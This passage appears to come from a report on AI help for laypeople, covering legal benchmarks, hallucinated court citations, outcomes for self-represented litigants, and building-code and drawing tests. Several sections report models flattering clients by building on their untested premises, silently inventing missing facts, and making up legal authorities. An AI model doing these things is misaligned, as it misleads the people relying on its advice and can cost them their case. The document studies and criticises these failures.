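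| Prediction made | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| After off-target questions | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| At once, without asking | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| After the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| After targeted questions | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| With the complete consultation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

All three models made worse predictions after asking off-target questions than after asking none. The experiment doesn't show why, but the models may have given weight to the answers just because they had asked for them. A layperson may take a string of questions as a sign of care, as they would with a solicitor, but this result suggests that the questions are reassuring only if they are about the right things. The experiment forced the models to ask bad questions, so it doesn't measure how often they ask them when not forced to.

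All these conversations used an AI model in place of the client. In a check by the legal experts, it answered direct questions correctly 94% of the time, which makes it more forthcoming than many people. LexPilot therefore repeated the test with less helpful clients. When the client was vague at first and answered properly only if asked again, Claude's score after asking fell from 0.518 to 0.478. When the client got something wrong and then corrected it, the score fell to 0.450. Claude scored 0.431 without asking anything, so it lost about half of its gain from asking with the vague client and nearly four-fifths with the client who made a mistake, though LexPilot describes these declines as limited.

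Models may do even worse with real clients, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did much better with a chatbot than people did. The consultations were also synthetic, with facts removed on purpose, and all came from Chinese civil law, where the disputes and rules of evidence differ from those in England or the United States. The 40% figure is therefore a rough guide to how much asking might help a tenant. The finding that asking usually helps, but less than having all the facts from the start, is more likely to hold elsewhere, because asking improved the scores of eight of the ten models and all ten did better still with the complete consultations.

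### Other tests of the same skill

How well a model seems to question clients can depend heavily on how the test scores its questions. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) tested 24 models on 60 consultations adapted from Chinese cases. Legal experts made the clients vague and emotional and had them hide facts that hurt their case. A model earned one point for asking about a detail, two for an important fact, and three for a fact that decides the case, such as whether a borrower had signed the loan agreement. GPT-5.2 earned 80% of the available points, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, earned 48%.

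This is good evidence that models have improved at finding missing facts. But the scoring deducted points for vague, biased or harmful questions, not for asking too many, so a model could do well by asking about everything. A tenant who got 20 questions in reply to one message might answer three and give up. Models limited to one question at a time, as in LexPilot, have to select the most important missing fact to ask about.

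*InsufficiencyBench* (2026), by Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, tested whether models hold back from answering when a question lacks a decisive fact. It contains 58 complete questions on American law and 144 versions with such a fact missing, annotated by practising lawyers and covering 24 jurisdictions. The researchers tested ten leading models in the summer of 2026. The median model identified only 44% of the missing facts. The best score was 0.46 out of 1 on a measure that also penalises false alarms but gives them less weight.

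Some models hedged their answers whether or not the question was missing a fact, while others made up the missing fact without saying so and answered on that basis. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly. For a layperson, a caution on every answer is almost as bad as no caution at all, because they can't use it to work out which answers to doubt.

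The client's manner also affects how much a model finds out. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models interviewed simulated clients in 461 Chinese and American cases, with up to ten exchanges before writing a legal memo. GPT-5.5 asked 58% of the questions that legal experts considered necessary, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked 36%. Each client appeared in four versions, with the same facts but a different manner. The models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell much less with clients who argued, presumably because people who argue also volunteer information.

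An inexperienced tenant is likely to be deferential, and someone ashamed of their debts may well be reluctant to talk. A good interviewer would help these people most. In one case, a reluctant client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph published online. Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps by assuming that the person in the photograph was identifiable and that the report beside it was fabricated, although the client had established neither.

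The models in these three tests have newer successors, but those probably share the weakness, since even the newest models in Deng and colleagues' medical test failed to ask many of the necessary questions.

### False premises

A false premise is harder to deal with than a missing fact, because the adviser has to contradict the client. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000. Which? reported that November that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both failed to notice the mistake. Business Companion (2025), a British guide to trading law, adds that both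 gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit.

ChatGPT probably had the right figure available. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal*, a journalist asked it where to put a lump sum of £25,000, without mentioning an allowance. It suggested putting £20,000 into a cash ISA because that was the annual limit. The two conversations may have involved different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that a layperson can get a wrong answer by including a belief they could have left out, and that it is safer to ask what the limit is than to state it.

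This was one question put to products that are now more than a year old. A current chatbot that searches the web might well catch the mistake. The mistake was also easy to catch because anyone can look up the ISA limit, whereas no website can show that the homeowner is wrong to call the wall "only a partition".

DLawBench tests whether models question what a client believes. Its simulated clients describe the case as the winning or losing party saw it, but the scoring relies on what the court found. The two accounts differ on about two-thirds of the facts. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 recorded 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but it handled only 10% of them correctly. The client believed that his employer had underpaid his wages, and the model built its analysis on that belief without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus.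 DLawBench calls this legal sycophancy. It is more dangerous than open flattery because the client gets what reads like a careful memo, without any warning that his own theory was untested.

### The cost of asking too much

Questions take time, and people may stop answering them. The Legal Design Lab at Stanford Law School warns that confusing questions at intake can discourage people from pursuing their rights. Questions about abuse or debt can also be distressing. Asking the homeowner about asbestos before explaining how to bleed a radiator would waste the homeowner's time.

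In LexPilot, Claude Opus 5 treated 39% of the complete consultations as incomplete and gave a verdict too early on 16% of the incomplete ones. If 44% of laypeople's messages lack a decisive fact, as in the pilot, then out of 100 people, about 22 would get a question they didn't need and about 7 would get a premature answer. On these figures, more than a third of Claude's requests for information would be unnecessary.

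That is probably a reasonable trade in law. An unnecessary question usually takes the tenant a minute, whereas a premature answer could cost them the deposit or the penalty. The LexPilot researchers also consider premature answers the more serious error. For a recipe or a blocked drain, unnecessary questions are the bigger problem, because a wrong guess does little harm and the person will soon notice it. A model should therefore ask more readily when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and an agent should ask most readily before sending a letter or accepting an offer.

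A model can keep the number of questions down by asking only while an answer could still change the advice. *Strategic Information Gathering in Legal AI* describes InfoGatherer, a system that works this way. It combines legal sources with the user's answers, keeps a formal estimate of what is still uncertain and uses that estimate to choose the next question. When a missing fact leaves only two or three possibilities, a chatbot can also answer for each of them, as Gemini did for the unpaid worker, and let the person pick the one that applies.

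### Free conversation or a fixed list

Experts can instead write the questions in advance and ask everyone the same ones. Steenhuis and Harvey's results show where that would help most. They studied FETCH, a tool that reads a description of a legal problem, asks follow-up questions and decides what kind of lawyer the person needs. They wrote 200 short descriptions, each with a hidden fact that should change the referral, and checked whether the tool asked a question that would reveal it. FETCH used several inexpensive models together with GPT-5, from 2025.

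The tool asked the right kind of question in 69% of cases, but the rate varied widely by subject. It was 20 out of 20 for drink-driving, 19 out of 20 for whether the person was a tenant or a landlord, and 2 out of 20 for domestic violence. One description included only the fact that the person wanted to separate from a partner after a lot of disagreements. The hidden fact was that the partner had cut off the person's access to money.

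A reader can usually tell what is missing from a description of a drink-driving charge or a rent dispute. But a separation can sound ordinary even when there has been abuse, which the person may be afraid to mention. Family law experts therefore recommend asking every client about domestic violence, whatever the client says at first. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of questions like these for certain subjects. A fixed set would also suit the homeowner's question about the wall, because a message about tools gives no hint that the house is listed or that the ceiling contains asbestos.

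When the simulated client supplied the hidden fact, the follow-up corrected 18 wrong referrals but made 4 correct ones wrong. The simulated client always gave the fact if the question matched it, so the tool would get less information from real people.

Fixed questions also avoid the problem of a model that writes poor ones. Before adding GPT-5, Steenhuis and Harvey tried to improve the questions from cheaper models by giving them more detailed instructions. An AI grader passed 90% of the resulting sets, up from 83%. An experienced lawyer who compared two versions slightly preferred the one with fewer instructions, and said that most of the time she liked neither. Staff at the Oregon State Bar were much happier once GPT-5 was included, at an expected cost of about $300 a year. A stronger model is therefore well worth paying for, but AI graders may be too generous about questions meant for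 people. (LexPilot and DLawBench also relied on AI graders, although in both cases these mostly agreed with legal experts.)

A fixed list of questions covers only what its writers thought to ask. Intake forms don't ask about voodoo dolls, and a form for neighbour disputes would not have uncovered the threats. Someone also has to write a list for each kind of problem, update it when the law changes and direct each person to the right one. Rule-based legal services, in which experts write both the questions and the possible outcomes, have these limits but produce predictable results.

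The two methods can be combined. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes an early pilot in Missouri that used legal aid organisations' written rules and a language model to screen people with housing problems. In such a system, the conversation can establish what kind of problem the person has, a fixed list can cover the facts that always matter, and the model can follow up on anything unusual in the answers. None of these studies compared the combination with free conversation or a form alone, so how much it adds is unknown. But it does address the weakness that was clearest in FETCH and also appeared in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

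A layperson can make a rough version without waiting for a developer. The tenant could paste the questions from an official claim form into a chatbot, ask it to go through them one at a time, and only then ask for advice. The homeowner could do the same with a council's guidance on removing walls. Experts have then chosen the questions, and the chatbot only has to explain them, which is much easier than choosing them.

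## How good AI legal help is, and what happens to people who use it

A tenant who has given a chatbot every relevant fact can still get bad advice. Researchers have measured the quality of AI legal help in three ways. Some give a model clear, complete questions and grade its answers. Others ask whether a lawyer would accept its work, such as a consultation or a draft contract. A few have looked at what happened in court to people who seem to have used AI.

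A tenant trying to get a deposit back cares most about what happened to people who used AI help, but that is also the hardest thing to measure. Test scores are far more precise, but they measure how often a model gets the law right when the question is well put, and don't show whether it would do as well with the tenant's own account of the dispute. A lawyer who reviews a polished letter can notice that it leaves out the best argument, though even a letter that lawyers admire may not get the deposit back.

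### Answers to well-put questions

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, is one of the most demanding recent tests. Fifteen practising American lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 research questions. Each question came with a reference answer and a list of requirements, nine on average, that a correct answer had to meet. Thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its links led to the sources it claimed. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, after a trial in which it agreed with the majority of three lawyers about as often as lawyers agreed with one another.

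| Model | Fully correct, with research tools | Fully correct, without tools | Partial credit, with research tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 6.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% |

The best models earned about 85% of the available marks but gave a fully correct answer less than half the time, because an answer can easily meet eight of nine requirements and miss the other. The failures were often serious, with models missing at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which include the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions.

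Without research tools, every model was fully correct less than 9% of the time, so it is well worth the tenant checking that a chatbot has looked up the law. But a long search is not a sign of a good answer. Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 steps per question and was fully correct on 15.5% of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 took about 12 steps, the fewest of any model.

These scores probably understate how well a chatbot would answer a simple question. The lawyers wrote the questions around new sets of facts and spent about four hours preparing each one, whereas the basic rule on deposit protection is on many websites. Newer models have also come out since. Average accuracy ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Housing was not among the eight subjects, and all the questions concerned American law, so none of the scores cover the kind of question a tenant in England is asking.

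The test also doesn't show that Claude is worse than a lawyer, because no lawyers took it. The lawyers who helped check the marking disagreed on about one requirement in six. *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a page by the law firm DK Law, reports that in an earlier Vals AI test, in October 2025, ChatGPT scored 80% on legal research questions and lawyers scored 71%. The two tests used different questions and marking, so the 80% can't be compared with the 42.9%. But the earlier test suggests that a chatbot could already match lawyers at answering legal research questions, at least when somebody else had written the questions.

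Older studies found much worse results. According to Drozdov and colleagues, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general models made up legal authorities far more often. Those results are out of date because the models tested are several generations old.

Training a model specifically for law may also help less than people expect. *LexRubric* (2026) tested models on open-ended tasks in Chinese law. Leading general models did better than most models built for law, probably because the specialist ones were smaller and older. The specialist models were language models trained on legal text, not commercial services with their own databases of cases. Most of the strong models scored higher on exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the client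 wanted, organise the facts and suggest what to do.

### Work that a lawyer would accept

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tests models on whole client matters, each with a fixed set of documents. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best plain model met about 83% of the test's individual criteria. On LegalReasonBench, a separate test last updated in October 2026, no model met every criterion on any matter.

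A draft that meets 83% of the criteria may save a lawyer hours, since the lawyer can find and add what is missing. It is less useful to a layperson, who doesn't know what the missing 17% is. Lawyers also prepared these tasks, which is Lou and Shin's objection to legal benchmarks in general.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, came closer to a layperson's situation. They collected 65 American court decisions about people who had given legal help without a licence, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They turned each into a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help that courts reserve for lawyers. They then put these to 23 models released from 2023 onwards. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% gave such help. Newer models gave it more often and were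 less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer. (Whether a chatbot can practise law at all is the central question in a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life has brought against OpenAI.)

Those figures cover what chatbots will do, not how well they do it. To judge the quality, four lawyers each read ten conversations in their own specialism. They found a great deal of incomplete and misleading advice, some of it dangerous. Their main complaint was that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts, rather than that they invented cases. LexPilot measured the same weakness in Chinese disputes. In immigration cases, the chatbots learned too little about people's circumstances and goals, then gave muddled options, including steps likely to bring those people to the attention of officials seeking to deport them. At other times the chatbots asked for sensitive information they didn't need.

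Forty conversations are too few to show how common such advice is. The lawyers also didn't review what human advisers would have said to the same people, many of whom could not have paid for an adviser. Lawyers have an interest in finding that their work needs a lawyer, and Escher and colleagues note that complaints about unlicensed practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. Still, the lawyers' criticism is specific, and it agrees with tests by people who had no such interest.

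Their paper also contains an example of a better habit, which is stating assumptions. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether somebody who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out was still employed. Its answer began with the assumption that the person was in California, so a reader in Texas would at least know which fact to correct.

### Invented cases and mistakes that are harder to see

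An invented case is embarrassing in court, but it is one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because a tenant who knows no law can search by name for any judgment a chatbot's letter cites. A real clause in the wrong place is much harder to notice. A letter that accepts half the deposit "in full and final settlement" uses a standard phrase correctly, and only a reader who knew about the penalty would see that the tenant was giving up the right to claim it. An omitted argument is harder still to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

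David Howorth, who works for the contract software company Avvoka, draws the same distinction in a Law Gazette article by Joanna Goodman. He says "a cited rule either exists or it doesn't", whereas a plausible clause can be real but wrong for the job. Alex Smith of iManage, another software company, adds that opponents tend to catch errors in court, while an error in a contract can stay hidden until something goes wrong.

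Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American court documents. Of these errors, 53% were citations of cases that didn't exist, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. A layperson could find most of the false quotations by searching the judgment for the quoted words, but would have to read and understand the judgment to find a misdescription.

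The best-known record of these incidents is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, plus a few in which the court discussed AI use without confirming it. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

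Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. In a separate Australian collection of 295 cases, self-represented litigants were responsible for 81%, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. These shares don't show that laypeople check their citations less carefully than lawyers, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. For the same reason, the tenant can't use the database to work out how likely a chatbot is to invent a case.

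The problem seems to be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, so the recent figures may still rise, but he thinks better models and tools explain most of the decline. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a similar improvement. Researchers repeated old tests on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026, and the newer ones almost never made up a source, though they approved of users' preferences more often than older models had.

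Judges now describe problems that a search for fake citations would miss. In Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, Wilson, a Washington state judge, recalls a document whose legal citations were accurate but irrelevant to the case. Renée Marie Bumb, the chief federal judge in New Jersey, says that AI filings often contain sophisticated arguments but don't address whether the time limit for the claim has passed. Wendy Beetlestone, chief judge of the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania, has seen people answer a motion to dismiss with AI-written reasons to grant it.

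Other judges see some benefit. James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., finds self-represented people's filings more coherent than before, though sometimes longer and more convoluted. The only invented cases he has seen came from lawyers. Judge Wilson would prefer a two- or three-page account of who the person is, what they want and why they should get it. A tenant can write that without knowing any law, and a chatbot may be more useful for tidying up the account than for adding legal citations.

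### What American court records show

To find out how AI-assisted cases end, researchers first need a way to identify them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, by two American doctoral students, Shah and Levy (2026), starts with more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases each year involved somebody without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in the 2023 financial year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 before 2023, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

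Nearly all of the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending against them. Most of it was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is setting out the facts, and there was little in areas such as patents. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made complaints easier to write.

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of the 1,600 complaints, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented people who used AI. That share may well be higher, because the archive they came from has too few documents by self-represented people.

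The outcomes of self-represented cases changed little. Shah and Levy compared only cases that had ended within 180 days of filing, because otherwise the older figures would include slow cases and the recent ones would not.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
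| The self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Cases took about as long as before, but more happened in them. In the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced an average of 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Shah and Levy worry about the extra work for judges. For the tenant, each additional document may also call for a reply.

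Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to identify which cases involved AI. He found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% to 16.9% of federal civil cases, and then studied 12,842 of their complaints. He had no record of who had used AI, so he scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words common in chatbot output. He set a threshold score using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints that people wrote without a court form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT came out.

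The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But they did worse. Of the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. More of the flagged cases also ended before the defendant had even answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance because the 6.4% represents just three wins out of 47. (These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because Cohen-Sasson counted only cases in which a court gave judgment for one side.)

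Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add legal polish without adding the specific facts a court needs. It may also lead people to file weaker cases, either because complaints are now so easy to write or because a flattering chatbot has told them they have a good claim. His data can't separate these explanations.

### The dispute over what the records mean

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy gave AI too much credit for the increase. Household debt has climbed since 2021, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies also dropped many of the cases they used to bring on the public's behalf, which left people to sue for themselves.

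Hardship caused by debt does not explain the figures well. If more people were being sued over unpaid bills, the number of defendants without lawyers should have risen. In Shah and Levy's data it fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. The retreat of federal agencies fits better, because it would lead more people to sue. It may explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise during the 2024 financial year, which ended before the change of government.

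Georgetown Law also doubts the detector. It says such programs can mistake human writing for AI writing, particularly when the writer isn't a native English speaker, and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. But Shah and Levy in effect did so when they ran it on the 800 complaints from before 2023, and it flagged only one. Self-represented people wrote few of those complaints, so the result is weaker evidence of how the detector treats their writing. Georgetown Law also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as written by self-represented people.

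The share of self-represented people who lost or had their case dismissed fell only slightly, from about 79% to 76%. Georgetown Law points out that these people now lose less often and settle more often, which hardly suggests a flood of hopeless cases. That is a fair reading of part of the table, but dismissals rose by about three points, and most people whose case a judge dismisses would say they had lost.

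As the response says, the increase in filings doesn't prove that AI caused it, but Shah and Levy acknowledge this themselves. They call their study descriptive and claim only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part, which seems correct. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts raises the remaining question of whether these cases would have come to court without AI. He says that nobody has been able to answer it.

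### Why neither study shows whether AI helps a given person

Even if AI caused the whole increase, the tenant could not work out from these studies whether using AI would improve their chances, because the people who sue now are a different group from those who would have sued before.

Suppose 100 people a year sue without a lawyer and 20 of them get some money. AI then improves their complaints, and 25 of them get money. It also leads another 100 people with weaker claims to sue, and five of them get money. The success rate falls from 20% to 15%, even though AI has helped five of the original 100 and made none of them worse off. The other 95 newcomers have spent months on a case and got nothing, and each has paid a $405 filing fee unless the court waived it. Shah and Levy's stable averages could likewise hide a large benefit to some people and a large loss to others.

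Cohen-Sasson compares people who sued in the same period, but the same difficulty arises. Those who relied heavily on AI may have done so because several lawyers had already turned down a weak case. They were also more likely to be suing for the first time (79.4% against 70.2%), and inexperience could on its own lead to dismissals. Some of the unflagged plaintiffs will have used AI for research or light editing, and some of the flagged ones may just have a writing style that resembles AI's. Cohen-Sasson claims only that complaints which look AI-written did worse, which is as much as his comparison can show.

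Both studies also leave out most of the ways AI might help with a legal problem. Court records don't include a tenant who gets a deposit back after sending one good letter, or someone who drops a hopeless claim on a chatbot's advice. Over 90% of American civil cases are in state and local courts, where the rules are simpler and more people go without lawyers, so the federal figures are a poor guide to deposit disputes, even in the United States.

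### One successful appeal, and the people who paid for mistakes

Lynn White, who had fallen behind on payments for her mobile home in Long Beach, California, lost her eviction case while represented by a court-appointed lawyer. She couldn't afford to hire another, so she represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, research cases and draft her responses. She got the eviction overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent, according to Marcus's *The new public defender*, which draws on White's interview with NBC News.

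White's case shows that a layperson can win with AI after losing with a lawyer. It doesn't show that she won because of AI, since the judge may have made a mistake that any competent appeal would have corrected. White also had the judge's written decisions to work from, which defined the dispute and left a short list of possible errors. Her task was therefore close to the clearly stated questions that models answer best.

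Marcus also describes a self-represented woman in a dispute with a school board who cited 42 legal authorities that didn't exist. Courts have often let such people off with a warning, but by March 2026 they had fined at least 24 self-represented Americans in cases involving AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. More than half had been fined since December, and the largest penalty was over $66,000. Charlotin told the outlet that invented cases were often only one reason for a penalty, and that many of these people had a habit of bringing hopeless lawsuits.

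Penalties for ordinary litigants tend to be smaller. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes the case of Oscar Brownfield, who filed a motion accusing his employer's lawyers of making false claims. The motion cited fictitious cases. The lawyers asked for $7,000, and the judge fined him $500. An Australian tribunal ordered a former Aldi employee to pay 1,230 Australian dollars in costs for pursuing an unfair dismissal claim with AI-generated arguments. The tribunal said he should have known the claim would fail, so checking the citations would not have spared him the costs.

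People who use AI for legal work can also lose their case. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he believes she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski's firm was on the other side, yet he thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer. In the same article, Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, says that about 80 lawyers and organisations had declined to take his discrimination claims against four universities. He and his son drafted the claims with AI, and one has partly survived a motion to dismiss. AI may have replaced a lawyer who could have won the Ohio woman's case, whereas Zhong had no lawyer for it to replace.

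These stories are not a fair sample, because winners like White talk to reporters and judges write about the people whose mistakes they catch. To find out how much AI helps, researchers would have to offer it to randomly chosen people and compare their outcomes with those of people who weren't offered it.

Work in Los Angeles comes closest. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes a randomised trial that Stanford researchers are running with the city's main court on eviction cases. The trial tests clearer paper notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents, not AI, and the researchers haven't announced results yet. They are separately piloting two AI tools. One helps court staff find legal errors before the court rules against a tenant who hasn't responded, and the other collects information from people and directs them to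 suitable legal help. A third project would use AI to help the two sides settle online.

The tool for court staff avoids many of the problems that laypeople have with chatbots, because the tenant doesn't have to ask it anything or judge its response. It could also help people who would never use a chatbot. In 2023, more than half of the tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases did not file an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment. A chatbot that only explained the deadline and helped these tenants file an answer in time might help them more than one that could win an appeal.

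## How good AI advice on building work is

The evidence on laypeople's building questions is thinner than it is for law or medicine. Courts record how each case ended, whereas nobody routinely records whether a beam a homeowner chose with a chatbot's help is strong enough. Most tests use exam questions or professional drawings, and the main evidence about householders is what they told a pollster.

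Advice on whether a wall can be removed draws on local rules, a load calculation, any drawings of the house, and its condition, much of which is hidden. AI systems are much better at handling some of these than others.

### Local building codes

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, which covers matters such as escape routes and fire-resisting walls. They used GPT-5 to draft questions and kept the 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions that two practising professionals approved. On the multiple-choice questions, Grok-4 scored 90%, Gemini 3 Flash 89% and Claude Opus 4.5 86%.

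Architects and fire engineers then marked the open answers from four of the models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average of 66 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both scored about 57.

The options in a multiple-choice question can hint at the right answer. In one question, an office tenant wants the escape route to run through a locked room containing paper and solvents. The options are to add illuminated signs, fit a wider door, restrict the route to staff, or avoid the room, and most laypeople could probably pick the last. One open-ended question is whether a restaurant with 80 customers may have a main exit that opens inwards. Answering it properly requires knowing that in Hong Kong a door serving more than 30 people must open outwards. Laypeople ask open-ended questions, so the lower scores on those are the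 better guide to the quality of advice they would get.

But a score of 66 doesn't mean that 66% of the answers were right, because the experts put each answer into one of six categories with fixed scores:

| Experts' verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 100 |
| Small inaccuracies that don't affect compliance | 90 |
| Cites a real clause that is irrelevant | 80 |
| Leaves out critical information | 60 |
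| Contains something made up | 30 |
| Misunderstands the rule | 0 |

A model that left out something critical in every answer would average 60, as would one that answered 60% of the questions perfectly and misunderstood the rest. The second would be far more useful to someone who could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had a major problem, meaning a score of 80 or less. This may be partly because the prompt asked for concise answers, while the experts deducted 40 points for a critical omission. All the models scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.5 getting 79 for clarity.

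The researchers also asked the multiple-choice questions without mentioning Hong Kong or its code. 12 of the 14 model settings they tried did worse, one did the same and one did better. Grok-4 fell from 90% to 84% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 86% to 81%. A homeowner can avoid this loss by saying where the house is and asking which code applies, though most models gained only a few points.

Qiu and colleagues left 32 of the 100 open questions out of the results because the experts disagreed too much about the AI answers. One architect might tell a homeowner that such an answer was fine, and another that it was badly wrong. Some of the disagreement may have reflected attitudes to AI, because some experts marked more harshly once they knew a machine had written the text. But Qiu and colleagues add that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. The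 homeowner then needs to know how the official who approves the work reads the rule, and neither a chatbot nor an architect can be sure of that in advance.

The open-ended answers the experts graded all came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better, especially if they looked up the building code. Research tools made a large difference in Drozdov and colleagues' test of legal questions.

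### Reading drawings

A homeowner who has plans of the house can upload them, and a chatbot will read the writing on them well. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *AECV-Bench*, found that the best models answered up to 95% of questions about the text on a drawing correctly. The same models were much worse at counting what the drawing showed. The researchers gave them 120 floor plans and checked how often each count was exactly right:

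| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

Plans usually label a bedroom in words but show a door only as a gap in a line with an arc beside it. Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the labels. Some of the errors may also come from the counting rules, which count a double door as two doors and a row of adjoining windows as one window. Gemini's count of doors was off by 15% on average, so on a plan with ten doors it would typically be one or two too high or too low. That is accurate enough for a rough cost estimate, but not for ordering the doors.

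Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026), in *AEC-Bench*, found a similar gap when they planted mistakes in real drawings from public construction projects and gave the drawings to AI agents. (AECBench, a different test by Liang and colleagues, covers knowledge of codes, tables and calculations.) In one task, agents running on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find notes that described the wrong part of the building. On two drawings, the agents could find the mistake from the text alone, and they did so nearly every time. On ten others, they had to follow a line from the note to the part it pointed at, and they scored 5%.

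Twelve drawings is a very small sample, but the agents' working methods help to explain the result. In 77% of all runs, they converted the drawing to plain text, which discards where things are. The question about the wall depends on position, because the homeowner needs to know whether another wall stands directly above it. The agents also made images of many of the drawings, but this didn't help them with the visual tasks.

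They did almost as badly when checking whether the products a contractor proposed met the project's requirements. The best score was 23 out of 100, largely because the agents reported many problems that didn't exist. An engineer could dismiss the false alarms, but a homeowner using a chatbot to check a builder's proposal might argue with the builder over one.

Most of the AEC-Bench researchers work for Nomic, a company whose tools for reading drawings were part of the test. With those tools, Claude Opus 4.6's score on technical questions about construction details rose from 36 to 79. On average, though, the tools didn't make agents better at matching notes to the parts they described.

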